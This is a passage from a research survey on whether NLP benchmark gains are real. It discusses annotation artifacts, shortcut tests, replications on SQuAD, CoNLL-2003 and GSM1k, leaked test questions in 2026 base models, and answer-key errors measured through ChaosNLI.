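Researchers had mostly looked for artifacts by listing suspicious words. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue for a much broader definition that counts any single word that predicts a label as an artifact, however natural the connection seems, because a sentence's meaning comes from how its words combine. "Amazing" is more common in favourable film reviews than in hostile ones, but a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone, since it could be negated or sarcastic. In a test of understanding, therefore, no word should predict the label on its own. In SNLI, which has three labels, a hypothesis containing "sleeping" should be a contradiction a third of the time. Gardner and colleagues call a task that meets this condition a competency problem.

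They then ask what happens when biased people collect the data, using a simplified model with two labels. A person draws an example from an unbiased pool. If it contains a certain word and has the label that seems wrong for that word, the person throws it away with probability *r* and draws again. Among the examples with that word, the favoured label then has the share

p = 1 / (2 − r).

With no bias (*r* = 0) the share is one half, and with total bias (*r* = 1) it is 1. A mild bias of *r* = 0.2 gives 0.556. Dataset size doesn't appear in the formula, so collecting more examples in the same way leaves the bias where it was. What changes is how clearly it stands out from chance. The usual test statistic is

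z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n),

where p̂ is the observed share, p₀ the share expected without bias and *n* the number of times the word occurs. For a share of 0.556, *z* is 1.1 after 100 occurrences, which could easily be luck. After 10,000 occurrences it is 11, which could not.

When Gardner and colleagues applied the test to SNLI, they found far more artifacts than earlier studies had listed, including ordinary words such as "for" and "to" (linked to neutral) and "there" and "near" (linked to entailment). Models had learned these associations. Given only a single word, a model fine-tuned on SNLI assigned the associated label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability for the most strongly linked words than for the most weakly linked ones. The difference was 2 points for a model fine-tuned on RTE, which has about a hundredth as much data.

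The size that made SNLI useful for training neural networks therefore also made detectable artifacts almost certain. The same is true of any large dataset written by people, unless their biases happen to cancel out. If every large dataset has artifacts, finding some can't show that the scores on a particular one are meaningless. If a word occurs often enough, the test will also flag it even if it shifts the odds by only one percentage point, which would hardly help a model. Gururangan and colleagues add that easy pairs can teach real inferences. "Animal" is a more general term than "dog", and a model that never saw such pairs might fail to learn that.

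### Do models take the shortcuts?

Researchers need a separate experiment to learn whether a model actually uses a shortcut that a dataset allows. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, picked SNLI questions that a model could answer without properly reading the premise. They kept each hypothesis and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. For example, the hypothesis that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert contradicts the original premise, which puts her in a lush green field. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara. A model that relies only on the hypothesis will keep giving the old answer.

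RoBERTa, fine-tuned on ordinary SNLI, got about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI questions right, compared with 91% on the normal test. A classifier that only counts words and short phrases got 16% of the edited questions right. RoBERTa was clearly using the premise, but it was right only 42% of the time when the edit turned a neutral pair into an entailment. Some of the drop from 91% may come from debatable edits, since the two annotators did not always agree on the new labels.

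*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) repeated the exercise on more tasks and datasets, with less reassuring results. Models trained on both sentences may still rely on one of them, depending on the task and the data. The trend over time is more favourable. *Statistically Profiling Biases in Natural Language Reasoning Datasets and Models* (2021) took models trained on complete questions and removed the premises at test time. BERT and RoBERTa lost much more accuracy than fastText and ESIM did, so the newer models depended more on the premise, which fits their gains on the hard questions.

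Timing also counts against the claim that progress was illusory. Gururangan and colleagues published before BERT came out. Their results show that scores in early 2018 were inflated, but most of the rise on GLUE and SuperGLUE came later, from models they could not have tested. Bowman's main example of underclaiming, or judging current models by older ones' failures, concerns SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark. In 2017, Jia and Liang added distracting text to its passages, which misled the best models of the day but not people. Papers were still citing the result years later as a fact about deep learning in general, including Linzen's in 2020, when it was already out of date. The best 2017 model that Jia and Liang studied had an F1 of 81 on the normal questions and 39 on the harder of their two altered sets. XLNet, from 2019, scored 89 and 69. As with the hard questions in MultiNLI,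 the gain was much larger on the test designed to expose shortcuts.

Bowman proposes that anyone who reports a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the current best, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model. HANS does fairly well by these criteria. BERT was state of the art when McCoy and colleagues tested it, and they chose the templates to match three hypotheses about language, without selecting examples that BERT had got wrong. The low score therefore reflects a real weakness in BERT, but later writers can't assume that RoBERTa or newer models share it.

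### Shortcuts in current language models

BERT could learn from SNLI's training examples that "nobody" signals a contradiction. A language model given only an instruction sees no such examples in its prompt, though it may have seen them during training. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tests what such models rely on by deleting every noun from the questions. The 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, an open model, scores 90.8% on intact MultiNLI questions. Without the nouns, it keeps 70% of its margin over chance on MultiNLI, compared with 23% on the first round of Adversarial NLI.

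Verbs and negations still carry some legitimate evidence, but a model that loses so little without nouns can hardly be relying on what each MultiNLI sentence describes. It may be using shortcuts or memorized questions. It doesn't seem to learn the remaining cues from the prompt, since five worked examples without nouns helped no more than five ordinary ones. Fine-tuned models can learn them, as RoBERTa did when it reached 77.7% on noun-free questions after training on noun-free data.

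Word overlap still misleads some models. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025) describes a tendency to answer "entailment" whenever the two sentences share most of their words. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) finds that accuracy on metaphorical sentence pairs tends to fall as overlap decreases and sentences get longer, and suggests that high overlap may explain the models' good results. This is only a correlation, and long, dissimilar sentences may be harder to compare. *Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference* (2026) is closer to HANS because it includes pairs that look alike although the first sentence does not entail the second. On pairs with *shika*, a particle meaning roughly "only", larger models generally chose the correct label and smaller ones often failed. Bowman's caution also applies here, because OLMo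 3 and the small Japanese models are well behind the strongest models of late 2026.

The bigger change since 2018 may be the use of language models instead of crowdworkers to write the data. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave SNLI's original instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral and asked them to write new hypotheses for a third of its training premises. The labels were easier to predict from the models' hypotheses than from the crowdworkers'. A version of BERT that saw only the hypotheses scored 72% on the human-written data and between 86% and 96% on the machine-written sets. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in a training set with about 44,500 contradictions. It also shared the crowdworkers' habits, since a classifier trained only on SNLI's hypotheses did better on GPT-4's hypotheses (88%) than on SNLI's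 own.

Careful construction can reduce the problem. *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026) builds a Hebrew inference dataset largely from existing question-answering, summarisation and paraphrase data. Its neutral hypotheses come from other documents on similar subjects, so nobody has to invent them. The stronger of two hypothesis-only classifiers scores 42% on this dataset and 58% on HebNLI, another Hebrew inference dataset. Chance is 33%.

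## Do the gains hold on newly collected test data?

The gains mostly hold for the fine-tuned models of 2016 to 2020. On new questions written using the original procedure, newer models kept nearly all of their lead over older ones. The results are more mixed for language models trained on web text. Some have memorised test questions, and many more have been trained on the kinds of question used in benchmarks.

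### What a lower score on new questions can mean

A model that scores 90% on an old test and 85% on a new one may have been trained on the old test's questions (contamination) or selected partly because it happened to do well on them (adaptive overfitting). In either case, the old score was too high. The drop may also come from distribution shift, in which case the old score was accurate and the model is weaker on the new material.

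Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, split the difference into three parts. In terms of scores, their formula is

old score − new score = (old score − A) + (A − B) + (B − new score),

where A is the score the model would get on an endless supply of questions of the old kind, and B is the same for the new kind. Adaptive overfitting makes the old score higher than A. Distribution shift makes A differ from B. The last bracket is the luck of the draw in the new test, which is small if the test has thousands of questions. Contamination also raises the old score above A, so a fresh test can show that an old score was inflated without showing why.

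A rough calculation suggests how much luck could raise the top score on a test set. The standard error of an accuracy p on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 90% accuracy on 9,500 questions, about the size of the test set of SQuAD (the reading-comprehension benchmark), the standard error is 0.3 points, and the luckiest of 100 equally good models would score about 0.8 points too high. On the 146 questions of WNLI, it would score about 6 points too high. Real models tend to make similar mistakes, which shrinks the effect, but the effect might grow as teams build on each other's lucky choices for years.

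### The slope and the gap

Researchers test this by running many old and new models on freshly collected questions and plotting each model's score on them against its score on the original test. The gap between the two scores is how far a point falls below the diagonal, where the scores are equal. The slope of a line fitted to the points shows how much the score on the new test rises, on average, for each one-point gain on the original.

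The example below has three models, listed from oldest to newest, and two possible outcomes.

| Accuracy (%) | Old test | New test, if its questions are harder | New test, if the models overfitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 65 | 69 |
| Model B | 80 | 75 | 76 |
| Model C | 90 | 85 | 80 |

The average drop is five points in both cases. If the new questions are harder, every model loses the same five points, the slope is 1, and C keeps its 20-point lead over A. If the models overfitted, the newest model loses the most because its developers had the longest time to exploit the old test. C's lead then shrinks to 11 points, and the slope is 0.55. The ranking is the same in both columns, so an unchanged ranking doesn't rule out overfitting.

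### SQuAD

SQuAD was a good candidate for adaptive overfitting because it had a competitive leaderboard and almost four years of intense use. Models answer each question with a stretch of text from a passage, and the F1 score measures the word overlap between that answer and a correct one. Miller and colleagues collected four new test sets with the original worker instructions, interface and pay (adjusted for inflation). One used Wikipedia articles from the same list as the original, in the versions online around June 2016. The others used New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews, with passages of similar length. Entrants had uploaded their models to the leaderboard, so the team could run more than 100 of them unchanged.

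They also answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves, after practising on 500. Their answers gave a stronger human baseline than the original crowdworkers' did.

| F1 | Original SQuAD | New Wikipedia | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 95.1 | 92.4 | 92.1 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 92.3 | 81.7 |
| XLNET-123 | 94.9 | 92.2 | 85.7 |
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 90.8 | 80.8 |
| BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo | 85.9 | 83.8 | 69.2 |
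| BiDAF (AllenNLP version) | 77.2 | 76.5 | 56.2 |

On the new Wikipedia questions, scores fell by 1.5 points on average, and the slope of new scores against original scores was 0.92. XLNet led the older BiDAF by 17.9 points on the original test and by 15.8 on the new one, so overfitting could account for at most about two points of that gain. The true figure is probably lower, because human scores fell by 2.7 points, as much as XLNet's, and people had not tuned their answers to the leaderboard. The models' scores also lie close to a straight line, without the flattening at the top that overfitting should produce. Miller and colleagues reported no evidence of adaptive overfitting.

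SQuAD's development set gave a harsher test, because its answers were public and developers constantly used it to choose between models. Scores on it still matched scores on the private test set for all but three models, which had trained directly on the development set. Comparing the two scores can therefore identify models that have learned the answers.

Models showed a real weakness on the other three sets, losing an average of 3.8 points on the New York Times, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon, whereas people lost 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0. Differences in answer types, sentence structure and the reasoning required explained little of the models' losses. Training on several question-answering datasets helped one model, Delphi, beat every SQuAD-trained model on Reddit and Amazon, but many others with similar training gained little.

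Yet newer models improved on these sets too. The slope against SQuAD scores was 1.02 for the New York Times, 1.19 for Reddit and 1.36 for Amazon, so each point gained on SQuAD came with more than a point on Reddit and Amazon. These slopes somewhat overstate how well the gains transferred, because good models had little left to gain on SQuAD. Between BiDAF and XLNET-123, errors fell by 78% on SQuAD and by 67% on Amazon. The gains still transferred well, though the models remained far less robust than people.

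### Twenty-four years of news

The CoNLL-2003 dataset was in use even longer. Its task is to mark the names of people, places and organisations in Reuters news stories, and its test stories date from December 1996. Liu and Ritter (2022), in *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?*, built a matching test from Reuters stories of 5–7 December 2020. They mixed in old stories while labelling, and their labels on these agreed closely with the original labels (an F1 of 95.5). They trained more than 20 models on the old training data and tested them on both test sets.

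Older designs did much worse on the 2020 news, and one built on LSTMs lost 20% of its F1. BERT lost 2%, while the larger RoBERTa and T5 models improved slightly. The slope relating 2020 scores to 1996 scores was 2.73, so each point gained on the 1996 test corresponded, on average, to a gain of almost three points on the 2020 test. Liu and Ritter concluded that the old test had understated progress.

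To check for overfitting separately, Liu and Ritter shuffled the original articles into new training, development and test sets and retrained the models. If the field had tuned its designs to one particular test set, scores should have fallen on the reshuffled one, but nearly all of them rose. They tried only one reshuffle, which may have produced an easy test set, but the result doesn't support the overfitting explanation.

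Liu and Ritter blame temporal drift, a change in the data over time. ELMo's word representations originally came from news of about 2007–2011. When they retrained ELMo on the same kind of text from 2016–2019, its score on the 2020 stories rose from 87.1 to 90.8, while its score on the 1996 stories barely changed. The loss between the two tests shrank from 5.7% to 1.4%. This also makes the slope of 2.73 harder to interpret, because newer models often had newer pretraining text. Some of their extra gain on the 2020 news came from seeing more recent names in that text. Newer text can't explain all of the gain, since the retrained ELMo still scored lower on the 2020 stories than on the 1996 ones, while RoBERTa did not.

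### Do the same methods win elsewhere?

Researchers who relied on SQuAD might also have chosen designs that work only on SQuAD. *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?* checks this by retraining 20 approaches from 2016 to 2020 on 32 benchmarks, with six training configurations for each pairing of approach and benchmark.

It measures agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A τ of 1 means the benchmarks agree on every pair, 0.8 means they agree on 90% of pairs, and 0 means they agree on half. SQuAD's τ with five other human-written benchmarks ranged from 0.77 to 0.94, even though one of the five focuses on arithmetic and another on combining facts from several passages. Part of this agreement reflects the large gap between pretrained models and the rest. Half of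 the 20 approaches used pretraining, and if the benchmarks had agreed only that these beat the others, τ would have been about 0.53. The actual values are well above that, so the benchmarks also agreed on smaller differences.

But agreement doesn't prove that the winning models understood more. The same researchers built a benchmark out of random words. Each question was a scrambled, partly reworded copy of a few words from the passage, with one word missing, so that a model could answer by rough matching. Approaches without pretraining ranked much the same on this nonsense test as on SQuAD. Better word matching may explain much of the progress before BERT. It explains the later gains less well, because pretraining didn't improve scores on the nonsense test. Pretraining did help on another artificial benchmark, which required knowing, for example, that "employer" and "employee" describe the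 same relation from opposite ends.

Model rankings on some artificial tasks did not match those on SQuAD at all. On bAbI, a set of simple program-generated puzzles, models tended to score either near 100% or near chance, so the scores give little basis for ranking them.

### School arithmetic and the web

SQuAD's organisers kept its test answers private, but the answers to many other benchmarks are on the web and can end up in the training data of large language models. The best-known replication for such models is of GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. These problems are quite different from language inference, but the replication has unusually good controls.

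Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, from human writers who used no language model. The new problems matched those in GSM8K in number of solution steps and size of answers, and were not noticeably harder. When people saw four GSM8K problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 22% of the time, against 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 new ones. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which were trained before GSM8K existed, also did about equally well on both sets.

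Some models scored up to 8% lower on the newly collected problems than on GSM8K's test questions. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every model size, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models of the time lost little or nothing. Models that assigned a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K's test questions tended to lose more (a rank correlation of about 0.6), which suggests that they had memorised some of those questions. But Phi-2, which lost 6%, still solved more than half of the new problems, so it had also learned some arithmetic.

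The leading models may have done well because their developers filtered the training data better, or because the models were good enough to solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of overfitting, and it would be odd for a company to clean the data for just one model. If they are right, equal scores on old and new problems don't show that a model's training data were clean.

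### Leaked questions in 2026

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) looks for leaked test questions in four public base models, which have been pretrained but not yet trained to act as assistants. Each model receives a few solved examples and one test question, and must keep writing after it answers. Base models often continue by making up more questions in the same format. If a model instead writes out another question from the same test set, and that question wasn't in its input, the model has almost certainly seen it before. The study counts a leak only if the whole question, its options or passage, and the correct answer all match, ignoring capitalization and spacing.

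The amount of leakage varied widely across 20 benchmarks. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and in one case copied a spelling mistake from the original. It also reproduced 85% of OpenBookQA, which tests elementary science, and 80% of GSM8K. The study's Anti-Hack score is each model's average, recalculated with every leaked question marked wrong.

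| Base model | HumanEval leaked | GSM8K leaked | Original average | Anti-Hack average | Rank before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.2 | 68.6 | 1st → 4th |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.0 | 75.0 | 2nd → 3rd |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.9 | 78.6 | 3rd → 1st |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 78.0 | 76.5 | 4th → 2nd |

This is stronger, more direct evidence of contamination than a drop on new questions. The change in ranking is less certain, because the Anti-Hack score treats every question a model had seen as one it would have failed. On GSM8K, ERNIE's score falls from 91% to 17%, yet the published figures imply that it solved about 86% of the problems it did not reproduce. Scoring each model only on questions it did not reproduce would give ERNIE an average of about 84 and leave it in first place. That average is probably too high, since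 the rest of a leaked test set may also have been in the training data, so ERNIE's true standing lies somewhere between the results of the two scoring methods.

GPQA, the graduate-level science test, shows more clearly how much leakage can raise a score. ERNIE scored 59% on it, while the other three models, which reproduced no complete question, scored 48–51%. ERNIE was right on 76% of the questions it had reproduced but only 50% of the others, so its lead disappears on the questions that did not visibly leak.

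The benchmarks closest to language understanding leaked much less. Each of the four models reproduced only 2–3% of DROP, a reading-comprehension test, and no complete item from HellaSwag, which asks for a sensible continuation of a short description. They reproduced 13–14% of WinoGrande, a test of pronoun resolution, but its questions come in near-identical pairs, so a model that sees one can write the other. The suite contains no NLI datasets, which researchers have checked for contamination separately. A lack of matches doesn't prove the training data were clean, because a model may have learned from a question without being able to recite it.

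Signs of leakage also appear in models after their later training. In the same study, Kimi-K3.1-Pro's output included rules found in a programming benchmark's hidden tests but not in its instructions on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with one task for its predecessor. When researchers altered 89 familiar coding tasks, Kimi-K3.1-Pro's success rate fell from 84% to 68% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's from 76% to 63%. These drops are harder to interpret because the altered tasks may also be more difficult.

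### How much does exposure raise a score?

Finding test questions in a model's training data doesn't show how much they raised its score. As an extreme case, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, deliberately trained very small models only on the test sets of HELM-lite, a collection of ten tests. One with 69 million parameters scored 88.5% on MMLU, the 57-subject exam, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 80.9%, but it scored zero on the one test they had left out of its training.

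In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measures the effect of milder contamination with better controls. He wrote 2,048 new programming tasks, each with four possible answers and no way to work out the correct one without a private piece of information. For each of two language models, he trained one add-on with the information for half of the tasks and another with the information for the other half, so he could compare a version of the model that had seen the answer to a task with one that had not. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, from a baseline of about 25%. Rewording the task hardly reduced the benefit, and restructuring it left a gain of 2.8 to 5.6 points, so paraphrasing a benchmark's questions is not enough to remove the effect of contamination.

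The size of these effects won't carry over directly to ordinary benchmarks. Singh's training data repeated each record 32 times, and by his account, *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) found that the effect on mathematics scores depends on how many copies of the test set are in the training data. His tasks also gave models no chance to reason their way to the answer, and a model that can already solve a question has less to gain from having seen it.

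### Practising the task without seeing the test

A model can also score higher because it trained on similar questions during pretraining, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call "training on the test task". They correct for this by giving every model the same training on such questions before comparing scores.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ranked 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks, including MultiNLI, RTE and Adversarial NLI. When they tested the models as released, the average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between two benchmarks was 0.52. When they first fine-tuned every model on each benchmark's training data, it rose to 0.76. Among the nine language-understanding benchmarks, it rose from 0.54 to 0.75.

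These results help explain why benchmarks seemed to agree more in the years of SQuAD. Researchers then routinely trained every model on each benchmark, so all the models had equal preparation. Today's models have had different amounts of relevant training, and much of the disagreement between benchmarks disappears once that training is equalized.

Social Foundations of Computation, the research group behind this work, reports that after models are adjusted for equal practice, newer and older ones follow the same relation between scale and accuracy on MMLU. By this measure, newer models do better on MMLU than older models of the same size because of practice. Gains from scale remain after the adjustment and may be real.

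Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, make a similar argument about mathematical reasoning. Versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with extra reasoning training beat the base model by an average of 27 points. Wang and Heckel then trained all the models with reinforcement learning, first on a single example with its answer and then on the test questions without answers. In the second stage, they rewarded whatever answer the model gave most often. The gap almost vanished. One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's outputs and stayed ahead.

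When Wang and Heckel let the models practise on half of the test questions and tested them on the other half, the scores were nearly the same, which suggests that the models had not simply overfitted to the questions. But practice may do more than make a model familiar with the format. Reinforcement learning on hard mathematics problems may also teach the base model to reason better, in which case it is catching up by learning what the other versions had already learned.

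### Which kind of overfitting?

Models fine-tuned between 2016 and 2020 overfitted only in the loose sense that they fitted one kind of text too closely and scored lower on product reviews or later news. The replications found almost no adaptive overfitting to particular test questions, so it can't explain the rise in scores. The replications cover SQuAD and CoNLL-2003 but not GLUE, where chance could affect scores on the smallest tasks much more.

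By 2024, some model families had probably memorised part of a popular test, although the GSM1k results suggest that this added less than ten points to their scores. In 2025 and 2026, a few open models had certainly seen many of the test questions, and unequal practice distorted comparisons among many more. These findings do not show how much the strongest closed models of late 2026 are affected, because the leak study examined only open base models and the studies of equal practice used fairly small models.

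## How much of the remaining error lies in the answer keys?

Many of the MultiNLI questions that strong models still get wrong are ones that people also disagree on. Questions on which only three of the five original annotators agreed make up a sixth of the development set but about half of RoBERTa's errors. Newer benchmarks have faulty answer keys too. In 2026, audits found errors in 42% of the problems in a leading mathematics benchmark and in about 30% of the tasks in a leading coding benchmark.

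### How a key limits the score

Suppose the key is wrong on a fraction *e* of the questions. A model's score is then

s = (1 − e) × a + e × b,

where *a* is its accuracy on the correctly keyed questions and *b* is how often, on the rest, it gives the same wrong answer as the key. A model that is always right has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, so it scores 1 − *e*, which is the label ceiling. It can go higher only by reproducing the key's mistakes, which it might have learned from training data with the same faults. Wrong keys also hide progress. If two models match the key's mistakes equally often, the gap between their scores is only 1 − *e* times the gap on the correctly keyed questions.

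Some inference questions have no single right answer. If 70% of people would call a pair of sentences an entailment and 30% would call it neutral, the majority vote of five people picked at random would be entailment 84% of the time. Over many such questions with keys set by that vote, one more person would match the key 63% of the time, the majority of another five people would match it 73% of the time, and a model that always picks the more popular label would match it 84% of the time.

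That model scores 21 points higher than the individual without understanding the sentences any better, because it always gives the majority label. On SNLI and MultiNLI, a single worker's label matched the key about 89% of the time, and even that figure is slightly inflated because the worker's own vote helped decide the key. A score of 91% therefore doesn't show that a model reads better than a person.

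### A hundred judgements per question

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 new labels for each of 3,113 questions from the SNLI and MultiNLI development sets. They chose questions on which only three of the original five labels matched the key. Careless workers probably explain little of the disagreement among the new labels, because about 40% of applicants failed the entry test and the researchers blocked another 14% for poor results on check questions with undisputed answers.

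The new dataset, ChaosNLI, helps distinguish mistakes from real disputes. One premise describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is "A woman is listening to music." The original key wrongly labels this an entailment, based on a three-to-two vote. Of the 100 new workers, 93 called it neutral, presumably because people can wear headphones without playing anything.

In another example, the premise is that tourist information offices can be very helpful, and the hypothesis is that some are very unhelpful. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, reports 25 votes for entailment, 49 for neutral and 26 for contradiction. Someone who takes "can be" as a hint that many offices are not helpful will choose entailment, and someone who takes it as plain praise may choose contradiction, so asking more people would not produce a correct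 answer.

The usual measure of such disagreement is entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of people choosing label *i*. It is 0 when everyone agrees and 1.585 when three labels are equally popular. The headphones question has an entropy of 0.37 and the tourist offices 1.51.

The majority label changed for 25% of the SNLI questions and 32% of the MultiNLI questions. The researchers had selected questions with low agreement, so these rates are not typical of the full datasets. The changed labels make up 3.8% of the full SNLI development set and 5.1% of the MultiNLI one. If all the other labels are right, a model that always chose the larger crowd's majority label would score about 96% on SNLI and 95% on MultiNLI. T5 scored 92% on MultiNLI, which would then leave about three points of room for improvement instead of eight, assuming that the test set has the same share of wrong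 labels as the development set.

Collecting more votes per question corrects mistakes but does not remove disagreements between annotators. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) used 50 independent annotators and a graded scale instead of three labels, and collected roughly 19,840 judgements. According to Nie, Zhou and Bansal, that study found that the disagreements were reproducible and so could not be just noise. ChaosNLI supports this. When a second group of 100 people labelled 200 SNLI and 200 MultiNLI questions, its majority label differed from the first group's on 6% and 14% of them, respectively.

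Difficult logic doesn't seem to be the main cause of disagreement. Choi checked whether disagreement depends on words such as "not", "most" and "only", which change what a sentence implies. These words explained only a few percent of the variation in disagreement between questions, at least within ChaosNLI's low-agreement sample.

### Matching the key without matching people

On ChaosNLI's MultiNLI questions, the larger version of RoBERTa agreed with the original key 67.4% of the time. The majority answer from the second group of 100 people agreed with that key 66% of the time. RoBERTa's lead is well within sampling error, since the human figure comes from 200 questions, but it would look like human-level performance on a leaderboard. Against the new majority labels, the second group's majority answer scored 86% and RoBERTa scored 63.5%.

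RoBERTa's score fell because it gave the old label more often than the new one on the questions whose majority label changed. It had apparently learned something about how the original workers labelled, beyond what most people would say. One likely source is the training set, where most labels are what the hypothesis's writer intended. The writer also cast one of the five votes that decided each label in the answer key. On SNLI, by contrast, the new labels raised RoBERTa's score by about four points.

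The accuracy of every model Nie, Zhou and Bansal tested fell as human agreement fell, from about 90% on the least disputed questions in ChaosNLI to about 50% on the most disputed. By a rough calculation, more than half of RoBERTa's errors on the full MultiNLI development set were on disputed questions. It missed about 520 of the 1,599 MultiNLI questions in ChaosNLI, and at its usual accuracy of about 90%, it would miss about 960 of the 9,815 questions in the development set. The researchers doubted that raising scores on disputed questions would be useful, and proposed comparing a model's probabilities for the three labels with the shares of people who chose each one.

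The models of 2020 did badly by that measure. On MultiNLI, every model's Jensen–Shannon distance from the human distribution was about 0.31, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. That is no better than giving each label a probability of one third (0.30), while two groups of people differed by only 0.07. But a model's probabilities may express its confidence in one reading rather than predict how people will vote, so a large distance does not necessarily mean that the model misread the sentences.

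### Language models on the old inference tests

By 2024, developers of large language models had almost stopped reporting inference scores. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan and colleagues examined whether inference benchmarks could still distinguish between models. They used SNLI, MultiNLI, HANS, the third round of Adversarial NLI, and αNLI, where the task is to choose which of two events better explains what happened between two moments in a story. They tested six base models: Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and three Mistral models, the largest of which was Mixtral 8x22B. Each model's answer was the letter to which it assigned the highest probability.

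Without worked examples in the prompt, every model did poorly on every test except αNLI. One example helped a lot, and more than three or four added little. This suggests that part of the initial failure came from not knowing what kind of answer was expected. With examples, the best models reached 80–90% on some tests, and larger models clearly beat smaller ones on all but αNLI, where the 70-billion-parameter Llama was already near the top at about 85%.

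Madaan and colleagues also trained two Llama-style models from scratch on 2 trillion tokens, to see whether the tests could track progress during training. They used the same models to check for contamination by looking for test questions that shared runs of eight tokens with the training text. Each model scored almost the same on the full test as on the questions that overlapped least. Large parts of SNLI and MultiNLI overlapped with the training text, probably because their premises came from public sources. Almost every Adversarial NLI question shared at least one such run, which left too few clean questions for a reliable comparison at the strictest setting. The result is reassuring about inference data in general, but the check did not cover the training text of the six released models.

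The researchers then read 40 of the largest Llama's supposed errors on MultiNLI and found some room for interpretation in every one. In one case, the premise is that "you could annex Cuba but they wouldn't like that a bit", and the hypothesis is that annexing Cuba is a great idea. The answer key's label is contradiction, but the model chose neutral, as did 31 of the 100 people in ChaosNLI. In another, the model was marked wrong for choosing the label that 66 of the 100 people preferred. The examples they print come from ChaosNLI, and if the rest do too, it is less surprising that all 40 were debatable.

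The next table gives a larger comparison that doesn't depend on anyone's reading of individual errors. It shows accuracy on ChaosNLI's low-agreement questions, scored first against the original key and then against the majority answer of 100 people. RoBERTa was trained on SNLI and MultiNLI, while the Llama and Mistral models were only prompted.

| Accuracy (%) | MultiNLI, original key | MultiNLI, 100 people | SNLI, original key | SNLI, 100 people |
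|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (large) | 67.4 | 63.5 | 74.9 | 78.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.5 | 51.0 | 55.3 | 55.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57.7 | 67.5 | 60.4 | 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 64.0 | 69.7 | 64.6 | 67.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 50.0 | 53.2 | 49.5 | 48.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 54.0 | 51.5 | 63.1 | 64.3 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 60.2 | 67.0 | 64.9 | 67.8 |
| Second group of 100 people | 66 | 86 | 77.5 | 94 |

On MultiNLI, the new labels raise the average score of the six prompted models from 55.9% to 60.0%. The largest Llama's lead over the smallest grows from 14.6 points to 18.7, so the old key understated the difference between them. The 405-billion-parameter Llama trails the older RoBERTa by three points under the original key but leads it by six under the new one. On SNLI, RoBERTa stays ahead under both keys, and the prompted models gain less than a point on average. Replacing the labels can therefore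 reveal progress that a faulty key obscured, but only on some datasets. Even the best model remains far behind the human majority.

Madaan and colleagues also found that the label probabilities of language models were closer to the distribution of human labels than those of BERT-generation models, and that larger size and further training brought them even closer. But models still differed from people much more than two groups of people differed from each other.

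Adversarial NLI appeared to have the most room for improvement. On its third and hardest round, none of the six models exceeded 70%. Later results are higher but not directly comparable. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, a commercially hosted model averages 77.9% over all three rounds, which is better than its score on MultiNLI. That average includes the easier first two rounds, so its score on the third could still be below 70%. Researchers still use the third round, as in *The ROI of Small Examples* (2026), which tests how best to choose examples for a prompt. ChaosNLI does not cover Adversarial NLI, so it gives no estimate of how much of the remaining error comes from disputed labels.

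### When only the test changes

FrontierMath shows how much a score can change when the model stays the same. The research group Epoch AI built the benchmark from 350 very hard mathematics problems, with 300 in Tiers 1–3 and 50 research-level problems in Tier 4. A program checks each final answer, so grading should involve little judgment. After reviewing a random sample, Epoch AI had estimated that about one problem in 20 contained an error.

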